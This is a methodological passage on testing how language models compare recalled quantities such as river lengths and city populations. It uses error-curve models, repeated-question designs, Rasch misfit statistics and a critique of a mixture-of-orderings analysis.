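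The classifier might have done the comparison itself, since subtraction is a linear operation. But in four of the seven models, its accuracy fell much less on close numbers than the accuracy of estimating the two numbers separately and comparing them. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those models had compared the numbers internally. They did not test whether changing the activations changed the answers, so their results show what information was present but not whether the models used it. If the same thing happens with rivers, a model could recall both lengths, compare them correctly and still name the wrong river because of its position in the prompt. The behavioural table would count this as a comparison error.

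Sasaki and colleagues used a stricter intervention in their study of quantities with units. They replaced parts of the models' activations with the corresponding parts from other questions and counted how often the models then gave the answer that the replacement implied. Guessing would score 50%. The models gave the implied answer more often when the replaced parts represented the difference between the two numbers and the difference between the two units than when they represented each quantity on a common scale. This suggests that even with both quantities in the question, the models did not mainly convert them to one scale and compare the results. But a river's name contains no number or unit, so the finding may not apply to recalled values.

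Combining the two approaches would give a much stronger test of recall-and-compare. Suppose a model recalls 1985 for Ronaldo and 1987 for Messi, and answers that Ronaldo was born first. Changing its internal value for Messi to 1983 should reverse the answer, while changing it to 1995 should not. El-Shangiti and colleagues' measure would count a reversal in either case as an effect. If the answer reversed only when Messi's value became earlier than the year the model separately gives for Ronaldo, this would be strong evidence that the comparison uses the recalled values. None of these studies has tested this with recalled facts.

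## Finding where the errors fall

Anyone with the pairwise answers and the true values can check which pairs the model gets wrong, even without access to its activations. Almost any account of how models answer predicts mistakes on close values, so the experimenter needs to know how many errors the gaps between values explain before attributing any to particular entities or parts of the scale.

### Error rates and the value gap

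Suppose a model retrieves the logarithm of each river's length with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A σ of 0.2 means that the retrieved lengths are typically wrong by about 20%. If the errors for two rivers are independent, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. The model picks the wrong river when this error outweighs the value gap g, the logarithm of the ratio between the true lengths. The chance of this is

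P(error) = Φ(−g / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Ratio of true values | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 1.25 | 6% | 22% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

A model with no information about lengths can produce the same curve. Suppose it always picks the more famous entity, and that fame and value, both on logarithmic scales, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Its error rate then follows the same formula, with σ equal to √(1−r²)/r standard deviations of the log values. If r is 0.62, the correlation that Chan and colleagues found between countries' mentions and areas, σ is 1.27 standard deviations. The model would then be right about 71% of the time for countries whose log areas differ by one standard deviation,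 and 95% of the time for those that differ by three.

The steepness of the curve is more informative than its shape. If the fitted σ is far below what judging by fame would produce, the model must be using better information than fame. The experimenter can also compare σ with the errors in the recalled values, measured as the standard deviation of log(recalled value / true value). If the recalled values are typically wrong by 10% but the comparisons imply a σ of 0.4, errors in recall explain only a small part of the wrong answers.

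### Fresh noise and persistent wrong values

The formula applies both to a model that makes a new recall error with every question and to one that has a fixed wrong length for each river. If the fixed errors follow the same normal distribution across rivers, both models have the same average error rate at each gap, so the error curve is not enough to tell them apart.

Repeating the questions can distinguish fresh noise from fixed wrong values. With fresh noise and a σ of 0.2, two independent answers about rivers 10% apart will disagree 47% of the time, and the majority answer will be right after enough repetitions. With fixed wrong values, the answers never change, so repetition doesn't correct the errors.

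The two kinds of error also produce different patterns in a round robin. Take 20 rivers, each 1.2 times as long as the next, and suppose the model always uses twice the true length for the tenth-longest river and the correct lengths for the others. It will wrongly put that river above the seventh, eighth and ninth. As with the wrong area for lake F, these three errors create no circular triads. If the model answers at random only when a question involves the tenth river, it will make 9.5 errors on average and produce about 43 circular triads out of 1,140, all of which include that river.

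Some errors recur whenever a question is asked in the same words but change when it is reworded. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) defines a robust world model as one that gives consistent outputs across equivalent prompts, and proposes splitting the variation in responses into components. For comparisons, this means asking each question several times in each of several wordings. Repeating the same wording shows how much the answers vary by chance, and comparing the average answers for each wording then shows the effect of wording.

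### The distance effect in people and models

Values are easier to compare when they are far apart, which psychologists call the distance effect. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes a 1967 experiment by Moyer and Landauer in which students at Stanford University picked the larger of two digits as quickly and accurately as they could. They took longer and made slightly more errors when the digits were close in value.

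People also compare two numbers faster when the ratio between them is larger. For example, they compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by one. According to *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), these effects together imply that people represent numbers on a logarithmically compressed scale. This is one reason to measure the value gap in logarithms, but a language model may not use the same scale.

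Early evidence from language models was mixed. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 was more certain about which of two animals was larger when their sizes were further apart. But it was more certain about consecutive months of the year than distant ones. Text often lists the months in order, so the model may have learned which month follows which without placing them on a scale.

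*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It used lists of 11 items ordered by one of five attributes: the populations of countries, US states and cities, the area of countries, and the body mass of animals. The models had to say immediately whether a statement such as "A > B" was true. The analysis covered the middle seven items of each list. In 82 of the 110 combinations of model and attribute, accuracy was higher for items six ranks apart than for neighbors. The evidence for any single combination is weaker, because a list of seven has only one pair that far apart.

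The researchers also gave the models an invented ordering of people by height, in a prompt that listed only the relations between neighbors. Fifteen of the 22 models were less accurate for people six ranks apart than for neighbors. Forty human participants showed the same contrast. They were more accurate at greater distances for pictures whose order they had learned through practice, but less accurate for new pictures whose order they had to work out from clues on the screen.

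Models are usually more accurate on pairs that are far apart in the ranking. This distance effect suggests that they place entities on some kind of scale, though it could be a scale of fame rather than length. If they had memorised only that each river is longer than the next and linked these facts together, comparing rivers far apart in the ranking would take more steps and should produce more errors.

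Russin and colleagues also looked for this scale inside Qwen3-32B. They found a direction in its activations that encoded the ranks of US states by population. When they erased this direction, accuracy fell and the distance effect largely disappeared, while erasing a random direction had little effect. But reversing the direction did not reverse the model's answers, so the answers depended on it in some more complicated way than a simple comparison of positions along it.

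### Errors that distance does not explain

Even when accuracy rises with the gap, the simple formula may not fit the results. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a Llama model comparing numerical magnitudes was right 75.2% of the time when the larger was 1.05 times the smaller, and 89.2% of the time when it was three times the smaller. A σ of about 0.05 would fit the first figure but predict almost no errors at a ratio of three. Fitting the second figure would take a σ of about 0.63, which predicts only 52% accuracy at a ratio of 1.05.

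One remedy is to assume, as Chawla and colleagues do in their own model, that a share α of the answers is random:

P(error) = α/2 + (1 − α) Φ(−g / (σ√2))

An α of about 0.22 and a σ of about 0.04 match both of Llama's figures. Two parameters can match almost any two figures, so testing the formula requires the intermediate ratios. In the same study, Mistral-7B's accuracy followed the difference between the magnitudes instead of their ratio. The experimenter should therefore fit the curve once with each kind of gap and see which fit better predicts answers left out of it.

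*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a weaker link between closeness and errors. Llama 3 8B compared numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, and got 6% of pairs wrong when they differed in the units digit and 3% when they differed in the tens digit. The paper concludes that numerical closeness does not significantly affect the error rate. The rate did halve, but it should have fallen much further if the model were comparing noisy magnitudes, since pairs that differed in the tens digit were ten times as far apart. The question included the numbers, so this did not test recall. But if a model recalls lengths as strings of digits, one wrong digit could turn 1,230 km into 2,230 km and make the model misorder lengths that are far apart.

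### Finding entities with too many errors

Once the experimenter has fitted an error curve, it can serve as a baseline for each entity:

1. Fit the curve to all pairs, estimating σ and α.
2. For each entity, add up the predicted error probabilities for its pairs and subtract the total from its actual number of errors. The result is its excess errors.
3. Count the circular triads that include the entity and divide by the total number of circular triads.
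4. Simulate a few thousand sets of answers from the fitted curve, keeping the true values, and repeat the first three steps on each set.
5. Compare each entity's excess errors and share of circular triads with its own simulated results.

An entity's position in the ranking affects both its number of errors and its number of circular triads. If the 20 evenly spaced rivers have a σ of 0.2, with fresh noise and no random answers, a river in the middle has 0.78 errors on average and one at either end has 0.39, because a river at the end has close neighbors on only one side. The difference in circular triads can be larger. In the earlier example of a model that guesses only between neighbors, each run of three consecutive rivers had a one-in-four chance of being circular. The longest river belongs to one run, the second-longest to two and the tenth to three, so their expected numbers of circular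 triads are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, even though the model guesses between every pair of neighbors in the same way.

Crowding has a similar effect. With a σ of 0.2, the model will get 43% of neighboring pairs wrong if each river is 5% longer than the next, but only 0.7% if each is twice as long. If the short rivers in a set are proportionally closer in length than the long ones, the errors will collect among the short rivers even if the model's estimates are equally accurate for all of them. The simulations allow for this because they use the actual values.

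The simulations also show how easily chance can make an entity look suspicious. With one answer per pair, a middle river in the evenly spaced example has three or more errors about 2.5% of the time. Three errors are not enough to blame a river, because a set of 20 will contain 0.4 rivers with at least that many on average. For four or more errors, the average is only about 0.03. A good way to set the threshold is to record the largest excess in each simulated set and flag only entities whose excess is greater than 95% of those maximums. This corrects for testing all 20 rivers and for counting every error against two of them.

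If the model recalls the tenth river at twice its length, on top of the usual noise, the river will have 3.3 errors on average. With one answer per pair, we would therefore often miss even a mistake this large. Collecting more answers helps, as does checking the direction of the errors. A river whose recalled length is too great will win comparisons that it should lose, whereas noise makes a middle river win and lose wrongly about equally often. Checking the direction doesn't work at the ends of the ranking because the longest river, for example, can only lose wrongly.

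A badly placed entity adds errors to its opponents' totals and makes the fitted σ too large. After finding one, the experimenter should remove it and repeat the procedure to see whether the other suspicious entities still stand out.

### Misfit statistics from exam research

Exam researchers have a similar problem. In comparative judgement, examiners repeatedly decide which of two students' scripts is better, and use the decisions to place all the scripts on one scale. *Paired comparison methods* (2007) explains that a script's position depends on how often it won and on the positions of the scripts it was compared with, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Misfit means that the outcomes differ from what these positions predict. According to *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012), misfit can reveal problematic scripts and judges while the judging is still in progress.

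The two usual measures, outfit and infit, come from the Rasch model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a person's ability and a test question's difficulty. Let x be 1 if an entity won a comparison and 0 if it lost, and let p be its fitted chance of winning. Then

outfit = average of (x − p)² / (p(1 − p))

infit = Σ (x − p)² / Σ p(1 − p)

where the average and the sums cover all the entity's answers. *TopicResponse* (2016) notes that both have an expected value of 1 and that outfit is more sensitive to very unexpected answers, while infit gives more weight to close contests.

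For example, suppose a river has an even chance of winning each of ten comparisons and a 99% chance of winning each of ten others. If it wins all ten of the comparisons it is expected to win, its outfit is 0.51 and its infit is 0.96. If it loses one of them, its outfit rises to 5.5 but its infit only to 1.34. A high outfit with a nearly normal infit therefore points to a few surprising answers about rivers ranked far from it. A high infit suggests that the river's position is unstable against rivers ranked near it too.

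Neither measure detects a wrong value that the model uses consistently, because the fitted strength will be wrong in the same way. To find such errors, the experimenter can calculate p from the true values and the error curve instead of the fitted strengths. Calculating p both ways distinguishes three cases.

| Situation of one entity | Fit to the true values | Fit to the fitted ranking | Circular triads |
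|---|---|---|---|
| The model always uses the same wrong value | Poor | Good | No more than in the simulations |
| The model's value changes widely between questions | Poor | Poor | More than in the simulations |
| The entity has many close neighbors | Good | Good | Many, but no more than in the simulations |

Researchers disagree about how much misfit is acceptable. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) excluded raters with fit values outside 0.5 to 1.5 in one analysis, while *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) used 0.7 to 1.3 for test questions and noted that there is no agreed standard. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* recommends simulating data that fit the model to see what range of values appears. The expected range depends on the number of answers and on a question's place on the scale, so a single cut-off would not suit every question,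 or every entity in a ranking.

High infit and outfit values deserve more attention than low ones. Winsteps' *Fit diagnosis*, a guide for users of Rasch software, describes high values as a much greater threat to validity and advises checking outfit before infit. Low values mean the answers are more predictable than the Rasch model implies. They will be common if the experimenter counts repeated greedy answers as independent.

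In exam research, judges have fit statistics too. No More Marking, which runs comparative judgement for schools, excludes judges from part of its national assessments if their infit is more than two standard deviations above that of the other judges. With a single language model, each wording of the question can be treated as a judge. If one wording has a much higher infit than the rest, it may have led the model to compare something different, such as metropolitan areas instead of cities.

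The experimenter should look for a cause before excluding such a wording. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) compared human raters with models that process images and text. Misfit was limited and sporadic among the humans, but it was more systematic among the models and differed between them. Collecting more answers is less likely to average out systematic misfit.

### Testing for value range, fame and region

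Errors may also cluster in groups of entities, even if no single entity stands out. A model might be worse at comparing short rivers than long ones, or underestimate the lengths of all the rivers in one region. To test whether errors depend on the size of the values, the experimenter can add the average log value of the two entities to the regression that predicts errors from the gap. If the coefficient on that average is clearly different from zero, pairs with the same ratio are harder in one part of the scale than another.

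Short rivers also tend to be obscure, so the same regression should include two measures of fame. The first is the fame of the less famous river, which shows whether the model makes more errors on obscure rivers in either direction, as we would expect if its recall is poor. The second is the difference in fame, counted as positive when the longer river is more famous. If the model favors famous rivers, errors will be rarer when this difference is positive.

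Recall errors can also depend on value range and fame, so σ may differ between pairs. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models' answers follow stable recalled values more often, so it makes sense to replace the common σ with the spread of several recalled values for each entity. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √(σ_X² + σ_Y²), where σ_X and σ_Y are the spreads for the two entities. If an effect of fame disappears after this change, it was probably due to less stable recall of obscure rivers.

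If a model recalls every Siberian river at 70% of its length, it will order the Siberian rivers correctly among themselves but too often put them below rivers from elsewhere. Counting wrong wins and losses between regions separately from errors within them would reveal this kind of regional error. Other groupings can matter for other attributes. For example, Lin and colleagues attributed models' east–west errors to negative longitudes.

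Because pairs that share a river are not independent, ordinary significance tests will report too many effects as significant, and a single badly misplaced Siberian river could make the whole region look unusual. A safer method is to shuffle the region labels among the rivers a few thousand times and count how often a random grouping produces an effect at least as large. The same method works for fame, but it is better to shuffle the fame scores only among rivers of similar length, because shuffling them across all rivers also breaks any link between fame and length.

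Testing many properties creates false alarms. With ten independent tests, one per region, and a threshold of 5%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one region will look unusual when none is. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but makes small effects easier to miss. Alternatively, the experimenter can look for patterns in one half of the data and test them in the other. For a claim about a region, the second half has to contain different rivers, because new questions about the same rivers could only confirm that those rivers are unusual.

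### One unstable entity or several orderings?

Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistencies in their models' answers differently. They propose that a model has several orderings of the cities or isotopes and uses one of them for each question. Their mixture model gives every ordering k a weight w_k, its own strengths θ and its own share of random answers α_k. The chance that an answer puts i above j is

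P(i above j) = Σ w_k ( α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(θ_jk − θ_ik)) )

where the sum covers up to five orderings. They summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally and about 1.4 if the split is 90% to 10%.

The table gives these numbers alongside the excess violation of strong stochastic transitivity described earlier, in percentage points.

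| Model | Orderings, cities | Excess, cities | Orderings, half-lives | Excess, half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 0.02 | 2.97 | not given |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.7 | 1.99 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 1.7 | 4.08 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 3.0 | 4.48 | 5.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 7.7 |

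The number of orderings does not closely follow the amount of inconsistency. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess but only one ordering, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had about four orderings and a much smaller excess. Chawla and colleagues suggest that partial knowledge leads to several distinct kinds of confusion, while a lack of knowledge leads to one uninformative ranking. That may be true, but one ranking with random answers cannot produce the excess, so it must have another cause in OLMo and the two Gemma models.

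Several of the numbers are also uncertain. The 2.97 for Qwen 3.6 35B comes from a fit that did not converge properly. Values near 5 may reflect the limit of five orderings. In tests on simulated data, the method worked less well with five orderings and failed when there were many orderings that closely resembled one another. A model with roughly correct information about city sizes would produce orderings that resemble one another.

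Denver is the clearest example. Different orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers place it third or 41st, but it is actually the 19th-largest US city. Chawla and colleagues report that 13.8% of the triplets that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. Denver belongs to 1,176 of the 19,600 triplets. If the average refers to the same model, about 15% of all violations involve Denver. That is more than the 6% expected for an average city, but most violations still don't involve Denver.

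An appendix to the paper gives a much higher overall violation rate for this model, 42%, without explaining the difference, so the contrast between Denver and the average is more useful than either percentage. Part of that contrast may arise because Denver is well away from both ends of the list and several other cities have around 700,000 people. The researchers left out cities whose populations were within 3,000 of the previously selected city's, but this still allows gaps of less than 1%. They did not simulate each city's expected violation rate. However, close neighbors could not move a city from 19th place to third or 41st, so if the fitted orderings are right, the model's figure for Denver must vary widely.

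One possible reason is that the model sometimes recalls the population of the metropolitan area instead of the city. Greater Denver has about 3 million people, more than any US city proper except New York and Los Angeles. A model that used this figure for Denver and city figures for the others would put Denver third. The model's written reasoning might show which figure it used, but the study analysed only the final choices.

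**Competing orderings or separate mistakes.** If this is what happened, the language model has two figures for Denver but not necessarily several complete orderings of US cities. The mixture model cannot easily distinguish the two because every answer concerns only one pair. Two orderings that differ only in Denver's position are the same as one ordering in which Denver's value changes. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate multiple orderings from noise correlated across comparisons.

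Comparisons between two unstable cities can help show whether the language model switches between complete orderings or each city's value changes independently. Suppose Denver and Detroit each appear near the top in 40% of questions and near the bottom in the rest, and Denver is slightly ahead whenever both are at the same end. If the model switches between complete orderings, the two cities move together and Denver always wins. If their values change independently, Detroit will be near the top and Denver near the bottom in 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, of questions, so Denver will win only 76% of the time. The experimenter can fit a statistical model of each kind without the Denver–Detroit answers, then check which one predicts those answers better.

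Another test is to ask the model many times to rank all 50 cities in one reply. If it has a few complete orderings, the replies should fall into a few groups, and the cities whose positions differ between groups should move together. This is only indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons, since writing a long list is a different task.

**Prompt effects.** The researchers pooled the answers from all wordings before fitting the mixture, so one of the orderings could reflect a particular wording. The excess inconsistency did not depend on this pooling, but they did not report whether the number of orderings did. They could check this for Denver by calculating its win rate against middle-ranked cities separately for each wording. The rates should be similar if the model switches between values at random, but some will be close to 0% and others close to 100% if the wording determines which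 value it uses. Fitting the mixture to three wordings and predicting the answers to the fourth would test all the cities at once.

**Overfitting.** A mixture of five orderings of 50 cities has 245 independent strengths, compared with 49 for one ordering, so it will fit the same answers better even if the extra orderings are meaningless. Chawla and colleagues therefore divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the orderings to four of them and predicted the win rates in the fifth. The mixture clearly improved the predictions for half-lives, which counts against overfitting there. For city populations, the improvement was small or absent. They attribute this to the language models having almost a single ordering of the cities, but four of the seven models had an effective number of orderings above two.

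The extra orderings could still be meaningful even though the improvement is small. Denver appears in only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, so much better predictions for those pairs would hardly change the average. Reporting the prediction error separately for Denver, Detroit and Louisville, which varied in the same way in Qwen 2.5 14B, would be a more sensitive test.

The mixture should also be compared with a simpler model, in which each city has one typical value but its own amount of noise. The separate noise levels add about 50 parameters to the single ranking, far fewer than four extra orderings would. If the simpler model predicts the left-out pairs as well as the mixture does, there is no need to assume several orderings.
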